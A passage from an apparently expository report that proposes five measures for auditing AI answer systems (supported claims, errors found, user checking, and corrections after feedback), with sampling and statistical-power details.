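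| Checks made | Users who stop checking when it matters | Follow volunteers' browsing, with a short diary for phone calls and labels | Fewer checks of high-stakes answers, without a matching fall in errors |
| Errors corrected | Complaints that lead nowhere | Report 100 confirmed errors through the ordinary feedback button, leave 100 similar ones unreported, and ask again after 30 days in several wordings | A smaller difference between the reported and unreported errors |

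The first measure takes only one claim from each answer because claims in the same answer tend to pass or fail together. With 500 answers in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, before any correction for the judge. People should label a new sample after every model update, and half the questions should change each quarter, so that companies cannot tune their systems to a fixed list.

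The third measure is the most informative and one of the most expensive. It includes right answers because someone who rejected every answer would otherwise get a perfect score. The auditors should also trace where the sources that exposed each error got their facts. If a growing share of these sources are AI summaries or copies of one page, independent sources are becoming scarcer, even if people still find the errors. With 200 wrong answers a year, the measure could detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent but not one from 60 to 55.

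The fourth accounts for people having good reason to check less as errors become rarer. The fifth needs its unreported errors because a new model may fix some mistakes even if nobody reported them. Asking about each error roughly eight times would show whether the wrong answer has disappeared or just appears less often.

The five measures are most useful when they move in different directions, which a single combined score would hide. If supported claims rise while useful answers fall, the system has probably started to avoid claims that are hard to source. If supported claims hold steady while people find fewer errors, the cited pages may be repeating the system's mistakes. If people find errors as easily as before but corrections stop, the problem is with the provider, and better citations will not fix it.
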